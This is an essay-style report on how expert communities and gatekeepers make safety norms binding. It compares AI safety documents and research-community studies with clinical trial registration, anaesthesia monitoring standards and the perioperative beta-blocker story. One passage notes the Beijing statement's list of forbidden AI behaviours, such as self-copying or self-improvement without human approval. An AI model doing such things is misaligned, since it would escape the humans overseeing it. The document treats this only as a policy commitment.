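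Maas (2019), in *How Viable is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?*, sees the nuclear experience as a sign that organised expert communities can help bring about controls on military AI. Nuclear scientists worked on government programmes, whereas AI experts are closer to commercial interests, which McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, warns might compromise some of them. McNamara also says experts' doubts about voluntary guidelines contributed to President Biden's order of October 2023, which made some safety assessments compulsory. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The experts had influenced a decision without gaining the lasting place in institutions that Haas describes.

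### Documents that people with different aims can share

People can also work together without sharing a theory. In 1989 the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer published a study of the early years of Berkeley's Museum of Vertebrate Zoology. The museum's director wanted evidence about how environments shape evolution, amateur collectors wanted to preserve a record of California's wildlife, and trappers wanted to be paid. They could all use the same specimens, maps and standard forms. Collectors recorded on the forms where and when they had caught each animal, which a trapper could do correctly without having any opinion about evolution.

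Star and Griesemer used the term "boundary object" for something flexible enough for each group to use in its own way, but firm enough for all of them to recognise as the same thing. The ABM Treaty arguably worked like this for different supporters, who wanted disarmament, stability or advantage.

An AI capability evaluation could do the same. An engineer might use the result to decide whether to release a model, an official to decide whether a rule applies, and an insurer to set a price. But they can agree on the test and still disagree about what passing it means. The engineer may take a pass as permission to release, while the official takes it as one requirement among several. Roytburg and Miller propose a test meant to bring safety and ethics researchers together. To pass, a model would have to resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safeguards) and treat different groups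 fairly at the same time.

Three documents on AI safety have had some success as boundary objects. One is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. The report gives readers a common way to sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. It makes no specific policy recommendations, so a government that wants strict rules and one that wants few can both cite it.

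There is little sign that the report itself has changed what companies do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frontier safety policies before the first full edition appeared in January 2025, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 other companies had promised to write their own. The report has probably done more to publicize the practice than to start it.

Roytburg and Miller complain that international reports of this kind have concentrated on technical control and existential risk and largely neglected bias and fairness. That is a little harsh on their example, the January 2025 edition, which had a section on bias. The complaint applies more to the 2026 edition, which narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped the separate section.

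The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities came out of a conference in April 2025. Researchers from companies, universities and public institutes, including Americans and Chinese, agreed on a list of problems worth working on. They grouped these under assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and keeping control of systems after release. Companies can agree to such a list fairly easily, because it commits nobody to solving a problem before releasing a model. If the list had changed practice, we would expect funders or companies to have taken up neglected problems because of it, but nobody seems to have traced such a decision to it.

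The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the closest of the three to Pugwash. Since 2023 they have brought together senior scientists, mainly from China and the West, who publish joint statements. Signatories have included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. The Beijing statement of March 2024 listed things no AI system should do, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. Biologists have sometimes agreed on limits to their own experiments in a similar way. The Shanghai statement of July 2025 asked governments to require safety assurances from developers and to agree on limits they can verify.

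In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites this as an example of rivals managing a shared risk. No public evidence connects the agreement to the scientists' Dialogues, and the two governments had their own reasons to avoid an accidental nuclear war.

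Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which parties acknowledge shared views or pursue the same goals in parallel, from collaboration, in which they work together. By that definition, the Dialogues' statements are coordination. Collaboration on safety is harder for rivals because it can reveal secrets or make the other side's systems more capable. But in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Both sides benefited, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Bucknall and colleagues think that verification methods and shared protocols may be similarly suitable for cooperation on AI.

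Some of the same people worked on all three AI documents, so the documents are not independent evidence of wide agreement. Bengio chaired the report, helped write the Singapore Consensus and signed statements from the Dialogues. He also chaired one of the working groups that drafted the European Union's Code of Practice. In Haas's terms, that role is a better sign of influence than any of the three documents, because the Code's signatories promise to do specific things.

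### How well connected are AI's communities?

Safety and ethics researchers probably don't count as one epistemic community, whose members share, among other things, views about causes and evidence. As Roytburg and Miller describe them, safety researchers tend to blame harm on a badly specified goal, and look for it by attacking the system to see how it fails. Ethics researchers tend to blame the social arrangements in which people build and use AI, and look for harm by auditing its effects.

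Roytburg and Miller, who found that 83% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics, also examined how the two fields connect. They began with 102,329 conference papers, kept those containing any of 216 safety or ethics keywords, and had a language model discard the irrelevant ones. They scored each paper by its balance of safety and ethics keywords, scored authors by their papers, and linked co-authors. The 83% measures homophily, the share of links that join people on the same side. If the two sides were equally large and people chose collaborators at random, it would be about 50%. At 83%, there are about five links within a side for every link across. The division is less sharp than this suggests, since 51% of the authors in the network had work that matched keywords from both fields.

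A few people provide most of the connections between safety and ethics researchers. The 1% of authors with the most co-authors lie on 58% of the shortest co-authorship chains between the two groups, and Roytburg and Miller conclude that the exchange between the fields is fragile. However, when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random among the same authors, the figure was still 53%. Most of the concentration therefore seems to come from the general pattern of co-authorship, in which a few people write with very many others, rather than from the divide between the fields.

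The figures on co-authorship distance are better evidence of a divide. They show that 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected within five co-authorship steps, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were shuffled at random. The gap is real but moderate, and this comparison cannot show whether safety and ethics are further apart than other neighbouring specialities, such as computer vision and language processing.

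AI ethics and AI safety may overlap more in the subjects they study than in the people who study them. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. Ethics researchers had long worked on injustice and tangible harms, while safety researchers had mainly worked on anticipating risks from AI capabilities. Both groups worried about transparency, reproducibility and inadequate governance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest starting with these shared problems and leaving aside, for now, the harder job of reconciling worldviews.

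The ethics and safety papers are not quite comparable. The ethics papers are the full proceedings of two conferences, but safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so most of the safety papers came from the websites of chosen laboratories and researchers. Some of the differences between the two sets may therefore come from comparing conferences with laboratories. Shared words can also hide different aims. An ethics researcher who asks for transparency may want the people affected by a decision to understand it, while a safety researcher may want to know what is happening inside a neural network.

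Safety researchers are better connected among themselves. *What holds AI safety together?*, a study by social science doctoral students, mapped co-authorship in 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025 and found over 95% of the 1,815 authors in a single connected network. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers but were less central than leading universities because they collaborated more internally, though researchers from these companies sometimes write together, as in a joint paper on models' written reasoning. Authors who had given different affiliations on different papers made up less than 10% of the total, but over 60% of the top quarter by how often they connected other authors. Most of these authors with multiple affiliations had changed jobs in mid-career. They are well placed to exert what DiMaggio and Powell call normative pressure, since they bring one employer's idea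 of good practice to the next.

The students chose 200 papers by hand to represent what practitioners regard as the canon. Readers replied that this was too few, and one pointed out that many safety papers come from fellowship programmes that use mentors from other institutions. When a fellow lists a university on such a paper, universities look more central than they are. The students agreed that this could be a problem and planned to check it.

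### Does a close-knit community spread its own assumptions?

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that the AI safety community passes on moral convictions along with its technical claims. They trace the community to overlapping groups interested in existential risk, longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions) and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. They studied online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Their example is an imaginary student who joins a reading group, chooses a career in AI to reduce its risks, takes a job building language models and follows the community's forums in the evenings. The student's friends, reading and sense of what counts as good evidence may all come to depend on one community, though no step is sinister. As members move into companies,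 universities and policy organisations, officials can pick up the community's priorities as well as its expertise.

Money and friendship also tie the community together. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Coefficient Giving, a funder with roots in effective altruism, had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. The evaluator METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These moves fit Haas's description of experts taking posts in institutions. They help ideas spread quickly, but they also make it hard to tell whether a company, an evaluator and a government office have reached the same conclusion independently.

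Defenders of the safety community have several replies. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. Peer review in computer science is also in poor shape, with overworked reviewers handing papers to ChatGPT. And safety researchers did not isolate themselves entirely by choice. The AI professor David Krueger says most academics regarded their subject as "very fringe" until quite recently. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh add that treating all safety researchers as committed longtermists is an oversimplification.

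These replies explain why the community developed as it did, but they do not show that its assumptions have had enough scrutiny. Every epistemic community has shared assumptions by definition, so having them is not in itself a fault. The American strategists were also a small circle, but at Udaipur they had to defend their theory to Soviet scientists who thought it was wrong, and the argument went on for years. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in ordinary machine learning venues, one common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

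## Who can make a shared criterion binding?

A shared criterion becomes binding when a gatekeeper can refuse people something they need unless they meet it, such as publication in a journal, a grant, an insurance policy or a contract. Most professionals depend on a gatekeeper in this way, though researchers who only want to reach their own colleagues can ignore a conference's rules. Insurers and courts acted as gatekeepers in anaesthesia, and journal editors did so for clinical trials.

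In the publishing game, a company's best choice could depend on its guess about what its rival would do. A gatekeeper can make that guess irrelevant by refusing everyone who skips the precaution, no matter how many do, so careful applicants no longer lose out to careless ones.

### When does a refusal work?

Suppose a research team values a paper in a leading journal at 10 and one in a lesser journal at 4, and skipping a precaution saves the team time and trouble worth 2. If no journal requires the precaution, the team gets 12 by skipping it and 10 by taking it. If the leading journals reject papers without it, a team that skips it gets only 4 + 2 = 6, so taking it is better whatever other teams do.

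This assumes that editors always notice. Let v be the value of the leading journal, w the value of the best journal that would still take the paper, b the benefit of skipping the precaution, and q the chance that the leading journal's editors notice. Taking the precaution is worth v. Skipping it is worth qw + (1 − q)v + b on average, so the precaution pays only when

q(v − w) > b.

With the numbers above, editors must catch more than one in three offenders for the threat of refusal to work. The threat can fail because editors seldom check, or because the next journal is nearly as good. If the second journal is worth 9, skipping the criterion is worth 11 even when editors catch everyone.

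Gatekeepers also face competition. A journal that refused good trials on its own would lose them to competitors. Editors who announce a rule together avoid some of this loss, and they also lower w for every team at once.

### How medical editors filled a register

Registering a clinical trial means entering it in a public database, ideally before the first patient joins, with the treatment it will test and the outcome it will measure. Suppose 20 teams test a useless drug, and each has a 5% chance of seeming to find a benefit. On average one of them will, and if only that team publishes, doctors will read about one success and no failures. A register would show them the other 19 trials. If a single team measures ten unrelated outcomes for a useless drug, there is about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one will look good by luck. Registration helps here too, because if the team has named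 its primary outcome in advance, readers can see whether it later switched to one that looked better.

According to *The ICMJE and URM*, medical authors had argued about unpublished trials for more than thirty years without making registration routine. A 1997 US law required registration only for certain trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening conditions. The government opened a register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. Its director, Deborah Zarin, said in *National registry has grown to near 30,000 studies* that the public did not understand why registers mattered until the outcry over undisclosed safety problems with the drugs Vioxx and Paxil.

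In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, a small group that included the editors of several leading journals, announced that its members would not publish unregistered trials. Teams that began enrolling patients after 1 July 2005 had to register their trials first, while those with older trials had until 13 September 2005 to register.

Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, counted the entries before and after that deadline. The register grew by 73%, from 13,153 trials on 20 May to 22,714 on 11 October, and new registrations peaked sharply in the weeks around 13 September. Universities, foundations and similar bodies had registered 273 trials of treatments and other interventions by May, and 4,825 by October.

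The 1997 law did not require many of these registrations. It applied to companies only when they tested a product under an investigational new drug application, yet the number of trials they registered outside that category rose from 77 to 1,348. The drug scandals and the bills introduced in Congress that year to compel registration may have helped, but neither easily explains why registrations peaked at the editors' deadline, or why 52% of the trials that universities and similar bodies added over the summer took place outside the United States. Part of the jump was a backlog of older trials, but Zarin said in 2006 that weekly registrations were still four times their earlier level.

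### Entries that told readers little

The editors wanted every entry to name the trial's primary outcome, but that field was optional in the register. Companies left it blank for 24% of the 2,670 trials they registered between the two dates. Pfizer filled it in for 221 of its 224 trials, while Novartis filled it in for 8 of its 239 and accounted for more than a third of the blanks.

A completed field could also be nearly useless. One of the three researchers read 657 entries from the ten largest drug companies and judged 17% of them vague, with phrases such as "clinical response". Only 31% gave both a specific measure and a time for taking it. A team that has promised to measure a "clinical response" can still choose among several measures after seeing the data. Some companies did improve their entries. In May, 120 of Merck's 132 entries had a term such as "investigational drug" where the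 drug's name should have been, but by October only 1 of 184 did.

Even the committee's own journals accepted incomplete entries. Huić, Marušić and Marušić (2011), in *Completeness and Changes in Registered Data and Reporting Bias*, examined 152 trials that these journals published between 2005 and 2008. For 11 trials (7%), the team gave no primary outcome anywhere in the entry when it first registered. For another 48, the team left the primary outcome field empty but gave the outcome elsewhere in the entry, bringing the total with an empty field to 59 (39%).

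### Journals that endorsed the rule without enforcing it

Hundreds of other journals said that they followed the committee's recommendations. In *Trial Registration Numbers Are Underreported in Biomedical Publications*, van de Wetering, Scholten and colleagues (2012) looked for registration numbers in the reports of randomised trials that a set of core clinical journals published in November 2010. The committee's own journals printed a number in 38 of 39 reports. Other journals that endorsed the policy did so in 95 of 190 reports (50%), and journals that had not endorsed it did so in 33 of 73 (45%). The difference between these last two groups could easily be due to chance.

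Neither the small set of journals nor missing registration numbers can account for a gap as wide as 97% to 50%. The 39 reports came from only six journals, which probably attract large, well-funded teams that would often register anyway. A trial reported without a registration number may also be registered, and the researchers found 14 more registered trials among those in journals that followed the policy.

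Many teams registered their trials too late for registration to serve its purpose. In *Is Mandatory Prospective Trial Registration Working to Prevent Publication of Unregistered Trials*, Scott, Rucklidge and Mulder (2015) looked at 181 trials in five psychiatry journals that required advance registration for publication. Teams had registered 61 of the trials late and had apparently never registered another 21. Only 26 trials, or 14%, had a clear primary outcome that the team registered in advance and never changed.

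Gopal, Wallach and colleagues (2018), in *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration*, found that 99 of 439 registered trials in the journals of US specialist societies were registered late, even with a month's grace. In 67 of these, the researchers could already have seen the primary outcome for their first patients by the time they registered. Another 47 trials were not registered at all, and 89% of these reported favourable results, compared with 64% of the registered trials. This difference is consistent with teams that did not register hiding their failures, although unregistered trials may differ in other ways too.

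The most recent study, *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (Blanco, Loder and colleagues, 2026), followed papers after an editor had noticed the problem. It traced 176 trials submitted between 2019 and 2021 to *The BMJ*, one of the committee's journals. None had been registered in advance in a register that the committee accepts. Journals eventually published 155 of them (88%), typically about a year after the submission to *The BMJ*, which itself published one. The 88% alone is weak evidence against the rule, because other journals often publish rejected papers. The stronger evidence is that 96 of the 155 appeared in journals that claimed to follow the same policy, and that only 24 openly acknowledged the defect.

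In the formula, w was close to v for many of these teams. Blanco and colleagues conclude that weak enforcement "dilutes this penalty". The committee cannot check which journals apply its rule, and in April 2025 it stopped publishing its list of journals that claimed to apply it, because of concerns about the list's accuracy.

Authors seem to know what editors expect. When *The BMJ* asked, 60 of 72 authors who had registered late said they had registered in advance. Some may have misunderstood the question or thought that ethical approval counted, but others may have given the answer they believed the journal wanted.

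Registration has nevertheless become much more common. *Registration of published randomized trials* combined 19 studies and estimated that the registered share of published trials rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015. Blanco and colleagues cite recent advance registration rates of 59% in rheumatology and 69% among Swiss trials. Among 149 published COVID-19 trials, *Investigation of trial registration as part of a research integrity assessment* found that 69% of those in journals that followed the policy were registered in advance, compared with 26% of those in other journals. This gap is much larger than the one in 2010, but the comparison cannot show whether the journals made teams more careful or careful teams chose those journals.

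### What the law added

A journal can't make a criterion binding on a team that doesn't want to publish. Van de Wetering and colleagues searched for the results of 599 trials on the Dutch register that were due to end by August 2008. At least two years after that date, they could find no publication for 287 of them. The register allowed them to identify these trials, but it couldn't make the teams publish.

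A US law of 2007 went further. It requires teams running the trials it covers to register within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and to report summary results within 12 months of the trial's primary completion date, as *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* explains. Detailed rules took effect in January 2017. But most of the more than 500,000 studies on ClinicalTrials.gov in July 2024 fell outside the law, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. The law is also laxer than the editors' rule on timing, so a team that registers 20 days after enrolling its first patient complies with the law but is still ineligible for the committee's journals.

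The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can seek penalties of up to $10,000 a day over unreported clinical trial results, but its own analysis found that results were missing for 29.6% of eligible studies, according to Clinical Leader's *FDA Nudges Sponsors To Disclose Clinical Trial Results* (2026). On 30 March 2026 the FDA wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials, asking them to comply voluntarily. The agency rarely takes formal action. As of December 2023 it had never fined anyone, according to the newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counted 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021. Two companies, Duchesnay and Addex, received noncompliance letters in October, according to Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (2026).

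The law therefore threatens a large loss, but with a very small q. Yet about 70% of eligible studies had reported their results, which is hard to explain by fear of fines alone. Reporting may have become a routine part of running a trial at many companies and hospitals.

### What AI conferences ask of authors

Academic careers in machine learning depend on large conferences, which could use the same power as the medical editors. In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring authors to include a statement of their work's broader impact, including possible harms. Under its guidance, researchers doing theoretical work could write that they foresaw no consequences for society, and reviewers could not reject a paper because of this statement alone, so a thoughtless statement carried almost no penalty.

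Two studies examined what authors wrote in their broader impact statements. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) found that the statements varied widely in how specific they were. Some authors discussed bias, privacy, jobs or the environment, while others wrote about technical gains such as efficiency. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2022) collected the statements from all the 2020 papers and found that authors also differed in how willing they were to discuss harms alongside benefits. It recommended better incentives and clearer guidance. Neither study could show whether writing a statement had changed anybody's research.

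In 2021 NeurIPS replaced its separate statement on societal impact with a checklist, which the organisers presented as a way to encourage good practice more broadly. The checklist covered societal impact alongside limitations, reproducibility and research ethics. Authors may answer "no" to a question if they explain why. By 2025 the conference warned in its instructions that it would reject without review any paper that lacked the checklist.

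The other large conferences have different rules. ICML's 2026 template requires an impact statement but provides a stock sentence for authors who see nothing that needs special mention. ICLR's 2026 rules required authors to disclose their use of language models but left statements on ethics and reproducibility optional. Like the trial register in 2005, these conferences can reject a missing answer much more easily than an uninformative one. None of them has a general requirement that someone outside the team check a safety claim before the paper is accepted.

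### A proposed code for AI safety research

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code for AI safety research, called ECAISA, in which this outside check is central. Navaie argues that a good average score is poor evidence of safety, because a safety claim has to rule out rare and severe failures. The code's eight principles include planning analyses in advance, reporting failures, keeping a register of what remains uncertain, and having an independent team try to break important results. The requirements rise with the stakes, so exploratory work needs little more than clear labelling and disclosure, while a claim used to justify releasing a model should normally meet all eight principles. Researchers may restrict dangerous or confidential material to vetted checkers, as long as they publicly record what they have withheld and why.

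Navaie accepts that a laboratory adopting the code alone would take on burdens that its competitors avoid, and suggests three ways around this. Conferences and journals could require replication packages and reports of attempts to break a result before accepting major safety claims. Funders could set aside 5–10% of their safety research budgets for teams that try to refute prominent findings. Regulators and standards bodies could write the requirements into codes of practice and purchasing rules, so that compliance would help a developer win contracts.

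These routes affect different people. A conference has most power over academics, who need its approval. A frontier developer can publish a system card on its own website, so for its most important safety claims w is about as high as v. Funders have little influence over a company that pays for its own research, although a team they fund could still test the company's published claims if it could get access to the model. Purchasing rules and regulation could bind developers directly. But Navaie thinks regulation would come too slowly to come first, and would rather start with conferences and funders. Those have the least influence over the companies whose claims matter most.

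The code has seven defences against empty compliance, and several address failures that also occurred in trial registration. Compulsory fields in reports of adversarial testing are meant to prevent blanks. Digital fingerprints of the released files would expose later changes. Conferences and funders would audit a random sample of papers, and a lottery would choose some major claims for independent verification. The other three defences are a public channel for corrections, a public log of everything withheld, and disclosure of any special access that outside replicators would lack.

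The audits probably matter most, because compulsory fields alone would not have stopped a drug company from writing "clinical response". How well audits deter depends on how often they happen, which Navaie leaves for conferences and funders to decide.

### What can ten papers show?

Navaie also reports a small pilot study of current practice. None of the ten AI alignment papers it examined cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break the paper's central claim, though nine discussed their limitations in some depth.

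With only ten papers in the sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share citing independent verification runs from 0 to 27.8%. If one alignment paper in ten cited such a check, a sample of ten would still contain none about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Navaie argues that the upper limit is low enough to show that the practice cannot be common. But the interval accounts only for sampling error, and Navaie coded all ten papers alone, so nobody can tell how often a second reader would have disagreed. The measure is also likely to miss some checks, since a paper can't cite a later replication by another team.

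A separate audit scored eight influential papers against the code, from 0 to 2 on each principle. A second person scored three of the papers and agreed with the first on 83% of scores. Navaie describes the results for independent verification as near zero in every group of papers, but the published group averages are 0, 0.75, 1 and 1. A score of 1 means strong checking by the authors' own team but no outside check. The audit therefore supports the claim that outside verification was rare in these papers, but does not show that their authors did little checking.

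Navaie calls the pilot figures indicative, and a larger study with at least 30 papers and two coders is under way. Another proposal is for a conference, funder or laboratory to apply the code to one group of projects and compare them with a group under existing rules. The medical editors applied their rule to everyone at once, which is one reason it is still hard to say how much of the later improvement they caused.

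## How much evidence does a safety norm need, and what if it is wrong?

Like the medical editors, a profession considering a new precaution can wait for better evidence while people may be coming to harm, or act on the evidence it has and risk making a useless or dangerous practice routine. American anaesthetists acted early in the 1980s, when they made continuous monitoring during surgery compulsory with almost no evidence from trials, and the practice has lasted. Cardiologists also acted early when they recommended beta-blockers for surgical patients, partly on the strength of randomised trials. A much larger trial then found that more patients died on the drug than on a placebo.

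### How anaesthetists came to watch every patient continuously

From the mid-1970s, far more American patients sued doctors, and anaesthetic accidents led to some very large payouts. The anaesthetist John Eichhorn recalls in *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety* (2020) that anaesthetists made up 3% of the medical faculty at Harvard's nine teaching hospitals but accounted for over 12% of malpractice payouts.

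Harvard's malpractice insurer, which the university's own institutions ran, asked whether the accidents were preventable. A committee under Eichhorn reviewed past claims and concluded that closer monitoring would have prevented many of them. The anaesthesia department adopted its standards on 25 March 1985, according to *Is There Minimal Essential Monitoring* in the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's newsletter. The standards required an anaesthetist to stay in the room throughout, measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and follow breathing and circulation continuously by at least one of several listed methods. Little of this was new, but some anaesthetists still left patients on ventilators while they took breaks, and others did crosswords between brief checks every five minutes.

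Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues published the rules in *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986), and reported that they had expected resistance but met none. Eichhorn had already taken the unpublished text to a new committee of the American Society of Anesthesiologists, which used it as a model. The society's delegates adopted a national version that October. It passed easily because most American anaesthetists already did much of what it required.

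Both committees deliberately called their rules "standards" rather than "guidelines" or "recommendations". In a malpractice case, the doctor's lawyers have to show that the doctor met the accepted standard of care. Eichhorn writes that anyone who injured a patient while wilfully departing from the new standards would certainly lose. Doctors therefore had a reason to comply whatever their colleagues did, just as researchers do when a journal refuses to publish unregistered trials. Islam and Auerbach write in *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety* that virtually every American anaesthetist came to follow the standards, although no government regulation required the monitoring.

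The society was slower to require the pulse oximeter, a device that shines light through the skin to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. In *ASA Adopts Basic Monitoring Standards* (1987), Eichhorn explains that the committee only "encouraged" oximeters at first because they were expensive, might be in short supply and did not always perform consistently. A former president of the society predicted that by the end of 1988 manufacturers would have sold enough for every operating room in the country. In 1989 the delegates voted to require oximetry or an equivalent measurement from 1 January 1990, as Eichhorn reported in *Further Changes in Basic Monitoring Standards Proposed* (1990). Priano (1990), in *PACU Oximeters Criticized*, objected that compulsory oximetry would hide bad anaesthetists' incompetence and make trainees dependent on monitors.

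Harvard's anaesthetists saw their insurance premiums fall by 33% in 1989 alone, and Eichhorn says they fell by 66% between 1986 and 1991.

### Did the monitoring save lives?

The falling premiums suggest that insurers expected to pay out less, and Eichhorn regards them as a form of proof, since insurers would not cut prices without a financial reason. But Islam and Auerbach point out that some doctors credit better training and safer drugs, which arrived in the same years, as much as monitoring. A doctor with a full record of monitoring may also be easier to defend in court, which would lower premiums even if just as many patients came to harm.

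Accidents are a more direct measure. In *Prevention of Intraoperative Anesthesia Accidents and Related Severe Injury through Safety Monitoring* (1989), Eichhorn reviewed insurance cases from 1,001,000 relatively healthy patients who had anaesthetics at the Harvard hospitals between 1976 and 1988. Anaesthesia alone had caused 11 major accidents, only one of them after the hospitals adopted the standards, but the difference was not statistically significant. Roughly a quarter of the period came after the change, so if monitoring had made no difference and accidents had occurred at random, there would have been about a 20% chance of one or none in that quarter. Eichhorn had also chaired the committee that wrote the standards, so an outsider's reading of the same cases would have been stronger evidence. His later review covered more patients and found that such accidents had fallen more than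 fivefold, but it also compared earlier years with later ones.

Danish researchers ran a randomised trial of oximetry in 20,802 surgical patients and published it in 1993. Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues (2014) reviewed it along with four smaller trials in *Pulse oximetry for perioperative monitoring*. Staff with an oximeter diagnosed low blood oxygen in 7.9% of patients, compared with 0.4% without one, and gave more oxygen in response. But 10% of the patients with oximeters had complications, compared with 9.4% of the others, and 1.1% died in hospital, compared with 1.0%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Even so, 18% of the anaesthetists said that an oximeter had helped them avoid a serious event.

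The trial was large enough to detect a fall in complications from 9.5% to 8%, so oximeters probably had no large effect on ordinary complications in Danish hospitals. But the trial was far too small to study the serious accidents that had prompted the standards. Harvard's 11 accidents amount to about one in every 91,000 patients. At that rate, the chance of even one among the trial's 20,802 patients was about one in five.

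Eichhorn answers the demand for a decisive trial by arguing that it would have needed enormous numbers of patients, and that no patient could ethically be asked to go without monitoring. He is right about the numbers. If monitoring cut major accidents from ten per million patients to two, a trial would need about 1.5 million patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. The ethical objection is strong against withholding all monitoring but weaker against withholding one instrument, as the Danish researchers did. Even their trial would be hard to repeat now. Pedersen and colleagues found no randomised trial of oximetry published after 2006, and note that many anaesthetists in rich countries will not consider working without an oximeter.

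Nobody has shown how many rare disasters monitoring prevented, but it probably prevented some, because most of the accidents at Harvard happened when patients were not getting enough air or oxygen, which the monitors detect.

### Beta-blockers before surgery

Beta-blockers slow the heart and lower blood pressure. Surgery triggers stress hormones that do the opposite and make the heart need more oxygen, so giving the drugs around an operation seemed a sensible way to prevent heart attacks. In 1999 a Dutch team led by Don Poldermans published DECREASE I, a trial it had stopped early because so many more patients seemed to survive on the drug. Trials stopped when their results look best tend to exaggerate the benefit. Even so, as *Quantity Over Quality* recounts, a US health agency called the practice a clear opportunity to improve safety, the National Quality Forum put it on a list of 30 safe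 practices, and a national programme on surgical care made it a measure of quality.

In 2004 P. J. Devereaux and others questioned in a Canadian medical journal whether the recommendations rested on reliable evidence, and in 2006 two medium-sized trials found no benefit from the drugs. The American cardiology societies still recommended them in 2007, based on retrospective analyses and two small trials, according to *Addressing the Global Burden of Trauma in Major Surgery*.

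By then Devereaux's team was finishing a much larger trial, POISE. *Effects of extended-release metoprolol succinate in patients undergoing non-cardiac surgery* (Devereaux, Yang and colleagues, 2008) reports on 8,351 patients in 190 hospitals and 23 countries who had arterial disease or were at risk of it. Half took the beta-blocker metoprolol, starting two to four hours before surgery and continuing for 30 days, and half took a placebo.

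| Within 30 days | Metoprolol (4,174 patients) | Placebo (4,177 patients) | Difference per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 176 (4.2%) | 239 (5.7%) | 15 fewer |
| Stroke | 41 (1.0%) | 19 (0.5%) | 5 more |
| Death from any cause | 129 (3.1%) | 97 (2.3%) | 8 more |

Metoprolol protected the heart, as cardiologists had hoped. The trial's main outcome combined deaths from cardiovascular causes with non-fatal heart attacks and cardiac arrests, and it occurred in 5.8% of patients on metoprolol, compared with 6.9% of the comparison group. Anyone who looked only at that result would have recommended a drug that raised the overall death rate. The strokes were also worse for patients than the heart attacks. About two thirds of the people who had a non-fatal heart attack felt no symptoms, while most survivors of a stroke needed help with everyday activities or were incapacitated.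 After a year, the excess in deaths had grown to 13 per 1,000 patients, Medical Xpress (2018) reported.

The main objection to POISE is that patients got a high dose without a gradual build-up, which *Effects of short-term bisoprolol on perioperative myocardial injury* suggests may have caused dangerously low blood pressure. Devereaux and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that trials with other doses and drugs pointed the same way, though they accepted that a different regimen might do better. In *Perioperative beta blockade in noncardiac surgery* (2014), a review for the American guideline, Wijeysundera, Duncan and colleagues concluded that starting beta blockers within a day of surgery increases deaths and strokes. Without the DECREASE trials, they had too little data to judge the effect of starting two or more days before. POISE therefore showed that one way of giving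 the drugs was harmful, but it did not test a slower start.

### Why did the guidelines take so long to change?

In 2009, a year after POISE, the European Society of Cardiology gave its strongest recommendation, class I, to starting beta-blockers in patients with heart disease before high-risk surgery. Poldermans, who led the DECREASE trials, chaired the committee that drafted the guideline, so he was helping to decide how much weight his own trials deserved.

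In late 2011 Poldermans's employer, the Erasmus medical centre in Rotterdam, announced that he had used fictitious data in one study and patients' data without written permission, MDedge reported. Poldermans expressed regret but said his actions were unintentional. A further report in 2012 stated that the centre could not guarantee the reliability of the DECREASE IV, V and VI trials, according to Retraction Watch (2012). The investigators did not examine DECREASE I, as the American College of Cardiology's *Meta-Analysis of Secure Randomised Controlled Trials of Beta-Blockade to Prevent Perioperative Death* (2014) notes.

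POISE also had fraud. Routine checks on incoming data raised suspicions about 947 patients in Iran and Colombia, and auditors who visited the hospitals confirmed that staff had committed fraud. The researchers excluded all these patients before anyone running the trial had seen its results.

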